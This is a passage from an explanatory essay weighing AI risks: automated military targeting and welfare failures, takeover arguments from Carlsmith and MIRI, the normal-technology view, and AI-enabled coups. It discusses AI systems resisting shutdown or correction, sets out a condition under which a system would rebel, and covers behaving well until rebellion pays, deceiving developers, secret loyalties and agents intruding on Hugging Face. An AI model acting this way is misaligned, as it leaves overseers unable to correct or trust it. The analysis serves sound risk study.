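These accounts are compatible. Maven could have recommended the site on the basis of an old record, and officers in a hurry could have approved it despite an appropriate warning on the screen. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. This resembles the problem in Christiano's whimper scenario, because an army can count the targets it hits every hour but may not know for years whether hitting them did any good.

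The Pentagon has published very little that could settle the matter. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command, the headquarters running the campaign, in April. An official told CNN that the delay since then was because failures going back years were being examined further. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) described a plan to hold them back until after the November elections. By November 26, after the elections, the Pentagon still had not released the findings. Most of what the public knows about AI's part in the strike therefore comes from anonymous officials.

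### Who answers for the result

In October David Petraeus, a retired US general, said he believed that a human had made the final decision at Minab. He may well be right, but that person would also have needed time to check the target to be an accountable human. An officer who approves a target without that time may have the power to refuse and may have to answer for the result, but does not understand the decision well enough.

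Philosophers have worried about a harder case, in which nobody can fairly be held responsible. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that we hold makers and operators responsible for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may behave in ways neither could have predicted. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that some of the harm they do will be nobody's fault.

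Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose an autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers did not choose that act, its commander did not order it, and punishing the aircraft would be meaningless. Sparrow thought a just war requires someone to be responsible for each killing, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

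One reply is that a commander who knowingly sends out an unpredictable weapon can be held responsible for the harm it does, much like one who shells a village without looking first. This seems right when the commander understood the risk. It is less convincing when an institution has told the commander that the system is reliable and left no time to check.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described what may happen then in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the institution behind it. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing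 conditions they had rarely practiced for. Much of the public discussion blamed the pilots.

In the Minab case, the government might punish a junior officer for approving the output of an overloaded process, or it might blame the software, which would suit whoever cut the staff or set the pace. Robodebt had no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described, because anyone could have worked out by hand what averaging would do. In both cases, the people who could have prevented the harm may suffer little for it, like the company that drops its review.

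### From a local error to a global one

None of these cases came close to ending civilization, except possibly Petrov's. To judge whether a future case could, it helps to ask how errors spread. Let *R* be the average number of further errors that each error causes before someone corrects it. The expected total from one initial error is

1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1/(1 − *R*), if *R* is below 1.

With *R* at 0.5, one error leads to a total of two, counting the first. With *R* at 0.9, the total is ten. If *R* reaches 1 or more, the errors can keep multiplying until there is nothing left to affect or something stops them. Closer links between systems raise *R*, and so do faster systems, because people have less time to correct an error before it spreads. A brake like the one in Chicago lowers *R*.

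Most automated errors stay limited even when *R* is briefly high, because they run out of things to affect. A stock exchange can close, and a welfare scheme covers one country. In August 2003, a software fault silenced the alarms in an Ohio control room. The operators missed a growing problem on the grid, and the failure spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power, most of them for no more than a few days. A longer failure that hit electricity, water, payments and food deliveries together would be much worse, and engineers might need communications to repair the grid and power to restore communications. But it is hard to see how even that would kill people on every continent.

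Nuclear weapons are the clearest exception, because weapons that can kill hundreds of millions of people are ready for use now. In one possible scenario, two rival states both use AI to interpret warning data and recommend responses. The first state's system mistakes a satellite launch for an attack and recommends sending mobile missiles out of their bases. The president agrees, since this seems cautious and easy to reverse. The second state's system detects the missiles moving and recommends a higher alert. The first system then detects that alert, which looks like confirmation of the original attack. After a few rounds, both leaders see several signs of war that appear independent but all come from one mistake.

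No machine launches anything in this story, so a rule that only a human may order a launch would not be enough on its own. AI could still shape everything that person sees and how long they have to decide. The danger would depend heavily on policy. Leaders who are prepared to wait for an explosion, as the Soviet leadership was in 1983, can survive a false alarm that might be fatal to leaders who plan to launch first.

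The four cases show that each part of such a disaster is possible. Programs can amplify one another, warning systems can be wrong while reporting high confidence, and officials can ignore warnings. The cases do not show how likely these are to occur together. Even a nuclear war that killed billions would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild. The faster argument therefore gives more reason to fear mass death from delegation than to expect permanent disempowerment.

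### Whether people would do better

People cause disasters too, so a case against automation should count the accidents it prevented as well as its failures. In 1986 the operators at Chernobyl disabled automatic safety systems to carry out a test, and the reactor exploded. Airliners have become far safer over the decades in which autopilots took over most of the flying, although better engines, training and air traffic control also contributed.

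Whether automation helps depends on the task. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times cites. Those figures are old, and the system may have improved a great deal since. Central Command evidently thinks AI can help prevent another Minab. It has tightened its procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). That could work well if the software compares each target with recent satellite images, but not if it relies on the same outdated record.

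A lower accident rate can also hide a new kind of risk. Suppose people run 1,000 chemical plants, and each plant has a 1% chance per year of an accident that kills ten people. On average, 100 people die each year, nearly always in separate accidents. Then one AI system takes over every plant and cuts that chance to 0.1%, which reduces the average to ten deaths a year. But there is also a 0.1% chance per year that a shared fault causes accidents at all 1,000 plants together and kills 10,000 people. This adds an average of ten deaths a year, so the total is 20 instead of 100.

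Automation makes these hypothetical plants five times safer, and most people would probably accept the risk of a rare disaster in exchange. Like the managers who dropped their review, they would probably never see that disaster. If the fault that caused it could also start a nuclear war, the improved accident record would be a poor guide to whether automation was still worth the risk.

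## The case that AI seizing control is the greater danger

An automatic safeguard stopped the Flash Crash, and ministers could have ended Robodebt whenever they chose. The software in both cases did nothing to prevent people from correcting it. People who consider takeover the greater danger worry about AI systems that would resist correction.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) contrasts a capable, power-seeking AI system with a nuclear accident. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but the AI system might also try to spread and be able to outthink the people trying to contain it.

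### From goals to resistance

Suppose a city asks an AI system to get a hospital built within three years. A supplier goes bankrupt, the council rejects the plans, and a flood damages the site. A system that only follows a fixed list of instructions will fail at the first setback. To succeed, the city's system has to notice each obstacle, make a new plan and keep going until the hospital opens.

That is all "pursuing a goal" means in this argument, and it requires no feelings or desires. The chess program Stockfish pursues a win in this sense, because whenever an opponent blocks one plan, it switches to another. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied AI alignment for two decades, argues in its 2025 statement *The Problem* that solving long problems and pursuing goals are essentially the same thing. If so, companies that want AI to manage long projects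 will get systems that pursue goals.

Developers may not get the goals they intended, because they don't write goals into a modern AI system directly. They adjust the system repeatedly until its behavior scores well, and several different goals can produce the same good behavior. David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes a simple agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. When they moved it to a place with plenty of keys, it collected the keys and ignored the chests. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* considers more worrying versions of the same mistake, in which a system trained to be honest aims only to appear honest, or aims at whatever its training rewarded.

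The next step in the argument is that power is useful for almost any goal, an idea called instrumental convergence. Whether the hospital system's actual goal is to help patients or only to finish buildings, it would achieve more with a larger budget and more influence over the council. The same is true of a system whose goal is to cure cancer or make paperclips.

There is a simple mathematical version. Suppose people can shut a system down, which leads to one fixed outcome, or leave it running, in which case it can choose among *n* others. If we know nothing about its goal, each outcome is equally likely to be the one it ranks highest. The chance that it prefers shutdown is then

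1/(*n* + 1).

With nine other outcomes, the chance is one in ten, and with 999 it is one in a thousand. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved much more general results of this kind in 2021.

The last step in the argument concerns shutdown. If the city switches the hospital system off in its second year, the system will not finish the hospital. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that for any goal that takes time, an early shutdown makes success less likely as a matter of logic, so a system has a reason to avoid it even without a survival instinct. Changing the system's goal would have much the same effect. But the paper accepts that this shows only an incentive and does not predict what a system will do.

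Whether a system acts on the incentive depends partly on its chance of winning. Let *a* be how fully it expects to achieve its goal if it accepts human control, on a scale from 0 to 1. If it resists, it has a probability *w* of succeeding, after which it achieves *b*. If it fails, people shut it down and it achieves nothing. A system that cares only about its goal has reason to resist when

*w*·*b* > *a*.

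Suppose *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 1. The system then has reason to cooperate as long as its chance of winning is below 60%, so it behaves perfectly at both 1% and 50%. If an upgrade raises the chance to 90%, the system has reason to resist, even though its goal has not changed.

This is why people who worry about takeover are not very reassured when weaker systems behave well. MIRI compares testing such systems to deciding whether to trust someone with great power by watching them play a board game. The player knows that you are watching and that the power isn't real.

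### Carlsmith's six claims

Carlsmith divided the argument into claims about the years up to 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. The claims concern AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or military strategy.

| Claim | Probability | Running product |
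| --- | --- | --- |
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
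| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith published his estimate of about 5% in April 2021 and had raised it to more than 10% by May 2022. He never put much weight on the exact number, and when he tried low and high values for each claim, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also warned that splitting an argument into many claims can lower the final estimate, because people are reluctant to give any single claim a very high probability.

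For anyone who thinks the first two claims are now settled, the other four together give a probability of about 10%. Most of the remaining doubt is about how hard it is to build safe systems and whether people could contain unsafe ones.

Carlsmith argued that safe systems might be possible to build but still lose out to dangerous ones that are cheaper and seem fine. He was unsure how often a system would succeed in deceiving its developers, since they would be looking out for deception. But he thought some companies would knowingly deploy risky systems, because of the same competitive pressure that leads firms to drop human review.

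He was fairly hopeful about containment. A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is terrible but would leave nearly everyone alive and able to respond. Governments could ban products and sign treaties, much as nuclear accidents led the United States to build fewer reactors. Containment could fail if AI abilities grew faster than people learned from their mistakes, or if safety measures were so burdensome that careful developers fell behind. It could also fail if some misaligned systems behaved well for years, until a crisis made resisting human control worth the risk.

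### Why MIRI expects extinction

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene soon and aggressively. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and president Nate Soares make the same case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superintelligence, AI far better than humans at everything. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* sums up the book's explicit premises: a superintelligence could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost surely want something whose pursuit would destroy us as a side effect, and every existing plan to prevent this will fail.

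Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore close to certain of claims that Carlsmith thought less likely than not. One reason is that they do not expect AI to stay near the human level for long. MIRI points to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go from scratch and surpassed all human players within three days. Go is an unusually favorable case, because a program can play millions of games against itself, while a new drug or engine needs physical tests. MIRI accepts that tests take time but expects a superintelligence to need far fewer of them. It suggests imagining, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than people, and so do nearly 200 years of thinking every week.

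Another reason is that they see no hope of controlling what such a system would want with current training methods. MIRI compares training with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste helped them pass on their genes until people invented junk food. MIRI expects training to similarly produce aims that match the developers' wishes only under familiar conditions.

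MIRI thinks an AI with strange aims would not leave people alone, because people need land, water, air and energy, which are all useful for other things. People could also build a second superintelligence with different aims, which would be a serious rival to the first. And if the AI built factories at enormous speed, their waste and heat alone could make Earth uninhabitable. The AI could do all this without hating people, just as builders, in MIRI's comparison, destroy the crabgrass on a construction site without hating it.

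Some economists' reasoning suggests that a superintelligence might keep people around as trading partners. Under the principle of comparative advantage, a country that is better at producing everything still gains by trading with a weaker one. MIRI replies that this holds only while the stronger party gains more from trading than from taking over. When cars replaced horses, people slaughtered many of the horses instead of continuing to feed them in exchange for the work they could still do.

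The book is least convincing about the period before superintelligence. According to Lawfare's review, it leaves three questions open: what happens in that period, how hard alignment is, and whether a misaligned AI would actually win. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The problem* guessed that three years of working with near-human AI would cut the chance of takeover to about a third. Optimists hope to use AI during those years to make the next systems safe, but MIRI considers such plans unsound because they rely on AI that is not aligned.

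### Would people lose the power that AI gained?

Most of this argument is about why AI would gain power. In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, Adam Bales (2024) asks why humans would then lose theirs.

Whether humans lose anything when an AI gains power depends on the kind of power. Power *over* people is the ability to make them do things they otherwise wouldn't. If one party gains it illegitimately, someone else must be under its control. Power *to* do things can grow for one person without shrinking for others. A researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and can do more, and so can the patients who recover. The claim that power helps with almost any goal is about power *to*, so it doesn't directly imply that humans lose anything.

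Bales finds two possible ways to fill this gap. An AI might seek power over people because it wants their labor or because it fears their interference. For this to happen, the AI would have to be strong enough to overpower people but weak enough to need or fear them, a range Bales calls the "Goldilocks zone". Force would also have to work better than trade. An AI that attacked people would risk retaliation from humans with their own AI systems, so it might prefer to hire people instead.

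The other possibility is that an AI harms people as a side effect of using its power. If it covered the world's farmland with solar panels, people would starve even if the AI had no use for them and nothing to fear from them. This does not depend on the Goldilocks zone, and it is closer to what MIRI expects.

How many resources an AI would seek depends on its goal. A system that must advise on one share purchase in the next minute has little use for the world's farmland, but one that aims to make as much money as possible, forever, might always have a use for more resources. Bales thinks it is an open question whether AI systems will develop unlimited goals like the second. He adds that a great many systems with small goals might together use up what people need. That outcome would resemble Critch's production web more than a takeover.

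Bales also distinguishes three losses that "disempowerment" can refer to. People might live under an AI's illegitimate control, lose the ability to build decent lives, or lose their influence over where civilization goes. They could suffer the third loss without the other two. In one of his scenarios, humanity keeps most of Earth and flourishes there, while AI systems build a civilization across the rest of the galaxy. Almost everything that happens is then beyond human influence, though many people might not mind.

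Bales concludes that if Yudkowsky's assumptions are right, the case that AI will disempower humans is fairly strong, but that the arguments for those assumptions remain speculative. This seems fair. Predicting extinction also requires a much more specific claim about an AI's goals than that they are misaligned, because a misaligned system with modest aims could do a great deal of damage and still leave people alive.

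### Why it might outrank delegation

Someone could accept all of this and still think delegation is worse. Those who rank takeover first usually give some further reasons.

An AI takeover could come sooner than gradual disempowerment, which has to spread through companies, courts, schools and armies and so takes years even if AI develops quickly. A takeover needs only a system, or a group of systems, capable enough to win. In 2025 MIRI would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two.

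An AI takeover could also happen to people who are determined to keep control, like the staff in the second version of the power grid example, who did everything right. Delegation becomes dangerous when people accept a trade, such as less checking for lower costs. A country could refuse that trade, keep engineers in every control room and still fall victim to a system that a foreign laboratory had failed to contain.

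A takeover would also resist correction, because a hostile AI system could study the people trying to stop it and adapt. People trying to reverse a bad decision to delegate face formidable obstacles too, as Robodebt's critics did, but these are cost, habit and disagreement rather than an opponent that adapts to defeat them.

Finally, humanity may not get a second attempt at making superintelligence safe. Engineers normally make technology safe by watching it fail and fixing it. MIRI argues that this method would not work for superintelligence, because the first serious failure could kill everyone.

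These reasons are better evidence that takeover would be hard to survive than that it is likely. Critch, who expected gradual loss of control to cause more extinction risk than sudden loss, could agree with all of them. Gradual disempowerment is also permanent by definition, so people could not undo it either. But a slow loss would probably give them more chances to act before it was too late, though they might not use them.

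### Mixed motives, obedience and rival systems

Thorstad thinks the argument is too quick to infer what an agent will do from what would be useful to it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To support a prediction of catastrophe, one must show that AI systems would seek so much power that humanity permanently lost its own, not just that they would find power useful or seek some of it.

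Thorstad also criticizes the mathematics. Suppose that instead of shutting a system down, people offer it "Dreamland", a huge collection of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that it can never leave once it enters. If Dreamland contains enough states, the same counting argument implies that most systems would choose to go there for good, yet hardly anyone would rely on that as a safety plan. Thorstad argues that counting possible goals is a poor way to predict the goals a particular system will have. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the street, but most people are still unlikely to harm her.

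This is a good objection to treating an AI's goals as random. It is weaker against the claim that training can go wrong in particular ways, as it did with the keys and chests. Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also defends part of the mathematics. He shows that when we know nothing about an agent's goals, we often can't say which of two positions gives it more power. An agent that is satisfied with most outcomes mainly wants protection from the worst ones, while an agent that is satisfied with only a few rare outcomes wants the means to bring them about. But near-absolute power would tempt both, because it would let them have whatever they preferred. The theory is therefore most informative about an AI that could realistically take over the world, which is the kind MIRI fears.

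A related doubt is that today's language models don't seem to have one overriding goal. MIRI replies that chatbots seemed aimless partly because they were bad at long tasks, and that they will look more single-minded as they improve. Thorstad instead sees a trend toward better moral understanding. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine it was a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up its research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model can give the right answer to a moral question and still not act on it.

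Carlsmith himself is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares about training AI to obey. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, his reply to their book, argues that they set the standard too high. An AI that will reshape the future without accepting correction would need nearly perfect values, but one that follows instructions only needs to refuse every chance to go rogue. An accountant with peculiar ambitions may still never steal from a client, and if an AI refuses to seize power in the same way, it no longer matters how likely an attempt would be to succeed.

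Carlsmith also thinks the comparison with evolution is misleading. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have made them care about it directly. Early in training, language models learn what people mean by honesty and helpfulness, so developers can try to make them care about those directly. He adds that people who treat each case of bad AI behavior as evidence that alignment is hard should also count the many cases of good behavior in unfamiliar situations.

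MIRI answers that training a tiger not to eat you does not make it care whether you live. Dogs are a more encouraging example, since many stay loyal in situations nobody trained them for, but no dog has ever become smarter than its owner. Carlsmith shares some of this worry. An obedient system might find a harmful plan that its scruples don't quite rule out, or it might disobey the first time obedience really mattered. He thinks relying on smarter-than-human systems with alien motives to turn down power might work but is extremely dangerous.

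The remaining hope is that many AI systems would keep one another in check. If one bank's system tried to steal, another bank's system might catch it. In the earlier inequality, rivals reduce an AI's chance of winning, *w*, and profitable trade raises what it can achieve by cooperating, *a*. Tarsney agrees that in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and nobody can hope for total control, we can infer relatively little about how AI systems will behave from the usefulness of power.

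But rival AI systems can cooperate. Carlsmith notes that copies of one system might coordinate much better than humans do, and that even systems with different aims might work together against people. Systems built in similar ways might also share the same flaws. A balance of power among AI systems might not protect anyone else. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, rival European powers agreed on rules for claiming land in Africa, and no Africans took part. People would be safer if some of the powerful systems were loyal to them, or if people still had something to offer in an alliance.

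## The case that the main danger lies elsewhere

Critch and Carlsmith disagree about which danger is larger, but both expect AI systems powerful enough that humanity might lose control of them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to spread slowly and people to stay in charge of it. Other critics expect extremely powerful AI but fear that it will obey its owners, and that a few people will use it to take power from everyone else.

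### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they also count as normal. They use the word to mean that AI will remain a tool, not that it will be unimportant. They reject both the hopeful and the fearful pictures of AI as something like a separate species. They offer this thesis as a description of today's AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future, and advice about how to treat it.

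The prediction depends on how new technologies spread. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates the three stages with an example from law. Training a better language model is invention, turning it into a useful tool for legal research is innovation, and getting law firms everywhere to adopt the tool is diffusion. Diffusion tends to be the slow part, because firms have to reorganize their work and learn when to trust the results. Similarly, factory owners who first bought electric motors often put one where the steam engine had been and gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners rebuilt their factories around electric power.

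Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, adds that there is a big gap between models and products, so a model's test scores don't show whether anything built on it is useful. The mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 therefore do not refute the thesis. No hospital or ministry had to change how it worked when an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

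In September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* called it strange that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 had won the normal-technology thesis new supporters, since one product reveals so little about where AI is going. By the same reasoning, one brilliant model should not lose the thesis many supporters. Since individual models are such weak evidence, the best test of the thesis is probably how quickly institutions let AI make important decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor are expanding the thesis into a book for publication in 2027, which will have to address much stronger systems than those of 2025.

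Growiec and Prettner also observe that people slow things down, but they see this as a drawback that firms will race to remove, while Narayanan and Kapoor see it as a brake that will keep working. Which view is right may differ from one institution to another. Courts could easily take decades to hand over decisions. The US military started the Maven project in 2017 and was using it to help choose targets in Iran nine years later, which is slow by a software company's standards but not very reassuring in an army.

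### Control without constant supervision

Narayanan and Kapoor also think the usual debate considers too few kinds of control. People often discuss only two options, giving an AI such good aims that nobody needs to watch it or having a person approve everything it does. Engineers control most dangerous machines in other ways, by restricting what a machine can reach, building in fail-safes, monitoring it for unusual behavior and auditing its records afterwards.

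A grid company, for example, could let its AI system balance supply freely but forbid it from disconnecting any district for more than two hours without an engineer's approval. A separate, much simpler device could enforce the limit, and auditors could check a sample of the system's decisions every month. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of this kind of control, much as factory workers went from lifting things to operating machines that lift them. People would still decide what to delegate and on what terms.

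They expect companies to want such controls because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Self-driving cars are an encouraging example. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended Cruise's permits, and the company's owner later closed the robotaxi business, while its rival Waymo kept growing. But that failure was public and easy to trace to Cruise. The market gives much weaker protection against rare disasters that mostly harm other people, like the one at the water plants.

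People who put delegation first can accept nearly all of this and still worry. Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not depend on quick adoption, since a society could also give up its decisions over 40 years. Someone also has to maintain the limits on the grid and understand why the limit is two hours. A company short of money might raise it to six and then dismiss the engineer whose consent it required.

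Those who put takeover first object that a system might be dangerous before it is widely adopted. The OpenAI agents that broke into parts of Hugging Face in 2026 were still being trained and tested, so they caused trouble without any customer adopting them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the harm stayed far short of a catastrophe, as it does in most security failures. That reply is good for systems of this ability, but weaker for systems that could hide better and do more before anyone noticed.

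### Pinker and Alexander

In the autumn of 2026, a quarrel between Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, and the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker brought related doubts to a wider public. Alexander had helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario that in one version ends with a superintelligent AI killing nearly everyone. In September Alexander challenged Pinker, a prominent sceptic, to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined because such debates are "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", but stood by the claim that most extinction scenarios are preposterous, starting with the one in which an AI turns human bodies into paperclips.

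Pinker first argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. He rejects the idea that intelligence is a single quantity that rises from animals through people to an all-knowing machine.

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answers that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that at some point AI will pass humans. Progress will eventually level off, but nobody has given a good reason why that should happen just below the human level. Alexander also points out that abilities tend to rise together. The models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in each. In 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models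 would stop failing at simple sums, such as adding one trophy to two, but GPT-4 then did that sum easily.

Alexander has the stronger argument about progress. But Pinker's point about experiments still holds, because testing a new drug or weapon takes time and leaves traces. Having to run such tests might slow a superintelligence down or expose it, although this does not show that people would win in the end.

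Pinker and Alexander also disagree about motives. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker argued that intelligence is the ability to find means to an end and does not bring a wish to dominate. The power-seeking argument does not depend on such a wish, only on an AI having goals that more power would serve. According to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical summary of the exchange, Alexander thinks a machine can have goals beyond those its builders intended.

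Pinker and Alexander's disagreement over electricity and chips is the one most relevant to comparing delegation with takeover. According to Robbins, Pinker regards AI's dependence on human-made chips and human-generated power as insurance against an apocalypse, while Alexander expects people to hand that power over. If Alexander is right, people could end that dependence themselves by automating chip factories and power stations to save money.

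*Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, November 2026) discusses Alexander's estimate that the chance of AI wiping out humanity is between one in five and one in three. Pinker dismisses such figures as "moods with decimal points", a phrase Robbins quotes. Pinker may have a point, since Carlsmith's own low and high estimates were very far apart. But someone who thinks the chance cannot be calculated has no more basis for calling it tiny than for calling it one in three. Pinker also teases the forecasters that 2027 is only weeks away. In the passage Pinker quotes, however, the killing happens in mid-2030, so a peaceful 2027 would not refute the scenario.

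The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) makes a different complaint in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*. He argues that AI is already hurting people and that constant attention to the end of the world has made the situation worse. Someone could accept this argument about where to direct effort and still think extinction is possible.

### A leader who needs no soldiers

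If Narayanan, Kapoor and Pinker are right that people will stay in control of AI, it still matters which people control it. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy.

Even dictators need other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers held back while lawmakers got into the building and voted the decree down, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office, it credited the citizens who had resisted and the soldiers and police who had been slow to follow orders.

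This protection could depend heavily on how many people must cooperate. Suppose a president planning a coup needs ten commanders to obey, and each has an 80% chance of doing so, independently of the others. The chance that all ten obey is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If AI systems that always obey replace eight of them, the chance rises to 0.8², or 64%, even though the two remaining commanders are no more likely to obey than before. Real commanders watch one another, so their choices are not independent. Two commanders left among machines may also be more afraid to refuse.

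Davidson and colleagues describe two further dangers. The leaders of an AI project could build secret loyalties into its systems, so that a military robot, for example, passes its security tests and later joins a coup. Senior people in an AI company or government could also keep the strongest systems to themselves, gaining superhuman help with weapons, strategy, persuasion and hacking that no opponent could match. *AI-enabled coups*, a summary by Forethought, the research group behind the report, names heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters.

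*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups* (Wiblin, 2025), an interview with the report's lead author, also covers forms of AI-enabled coup that don't involve troops in the capital, in which private groups build their own AI-controlled forces or elected leaders use AI to dismantle checks and balances.

### The yogurt and its owners

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes a slower way for a few people to gain power over the rest, and asks who will control the people who control AI. He begins with a cartoon in which a laboratory accident produces a superintelligent yogurt. The yogurt offers to solve America's problems, asks for Ohio in return, and eventually gains supreme power over the country. Carvalho takes the yogurt to represent the economic and political elite that AI will create, though most viewers would take it to represent AI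 itself.

In Carvalho's scenario, governments desperate for growth and afraid of foreign rivals exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies absorb much of the economy, including energy and logistics, and become partners of the security state. They can then punish a firm or a country by cutting off its access to AI. This works only if the leading companies stay ahead of cheap competitors, and they may not.

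The next part of Carvalho's argument does not depend on a monopoly. Rich countries built public schools, pensions and health services partly to head off revolution and partly because their elites needed productive workers. Once AI and robots do the work, elites have reason to undo those reforms and little reason to pay for a universal basic income. Kulveit and colleagues make much the same point about institutions that no longer need people, but Carvalho concentrates on those who would gain. At the extreme, elites who get everything they want from machines might see no reason for everyone else to exist.

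Carvalho adds that people may stop investing in difficult skills when AI is better at them, so human productivity could collapse rather than stay constant as AI improves. Growiec and Prettner expect explosive growth, but Carvalho thinks output might even shrink. The whole scenario is a "tail risk", meaning that it is unlikely but deserves attention because it would be so bad. It also depends on elites being fairly united and fairly heartless. Many rich people care what happens to others, and rival elites have often sought popular support against each other, though they may do so less when the public has nothing useful to offer them.

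### When AI obeys

In an AI-enabled coup, the AI systems obey the leader, who can still stop them, so the coup is neither an active nor a passive loss of control. Almost everyone else still loses their influence. The leader may understand each decision and be able to change it, but is accountable to nobody.

Firmer control of AI could therefore make this danger worse. If developers learned to make AI obey any order from its owner, they would remove much of the reason to fear AI takeover, but they would also give a plotter ideal soldiers. Requiring a human to approve every use of force would not help if that human were the plotter. A system that refused illegal orders would help, but some of its developers would worry that it might refuse other orders too.

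People who consider AI takeover the greater danger reply that anyone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it. Someone who replaces an army with AI can no longer use the army to restrain the AI, so if the systems have aims of their own, the coup puts them in control of the country. If MIRI is right that nobody could control a superintelligence, the plotter would die along with everyone else. A successful tyranny would at least leave people alive, and it could end when the tyrant died. But Carvalho thinks AI tyranny may not be much better than "AI Armageddon", and it might outlast the ruler if obedient systems kept enforcing the ruler's wishes.

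Those who consider delegation the greater danger can point out that someone plotting to seize power through AI can capture only what people have already handed over to it. A general cannot turn an automated army against a country that still relies on human soldiers. A plotter who succeeded might not stay in control for long. A ruler who governs through millions of AI systems has to rely on their reports, as the grid managers rely on their dashboard, and competition with foreign rivals would push the ruler to delegate even more.

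Neither reply makes the coup itself less likely. People have attempted hundreds of coups since 1950, so we know that some humans want absolute power, whereas the motives of a future AI are uncertain. Nobody has yet seen a coup without soldiers, which would need robots or weapons that can do a soldier's job. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption will be slow, legislatures and courts should have years to find out whom those machines obey, unless someone has built a hidden loyalty into them. But an elected leader who only wanted to get around the civil service might not need robots.

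## The case for handing control to AI on purpose

Nearly everyone discussed so far treats the loss of human control as something to prevent, but some people think humanity should eventually choose to give up control. They want a handover, a deliberate transfer of lasting authority over society to AI systems that people have judged trustworthy. In gradual disempowerment, by contrast, people lose their influence without deciding to give it up. The managers of the unstaffed power grid drifted into dependence, whereas in a handover a parliament might vote, after years of trials, to let an AI system run the grid and to stop second-guessing it.

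Most supporters of handover want humanity to survive and do well. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026), a science and technology writer, separates them from a smaller group who would be content for machines to replace people. Teslo had recently moved to San Francisco and found support for handover alarmingly common there. One employee of a large AI company told her that handover was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed and that it was much better than everyone dying.

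### Government as a service

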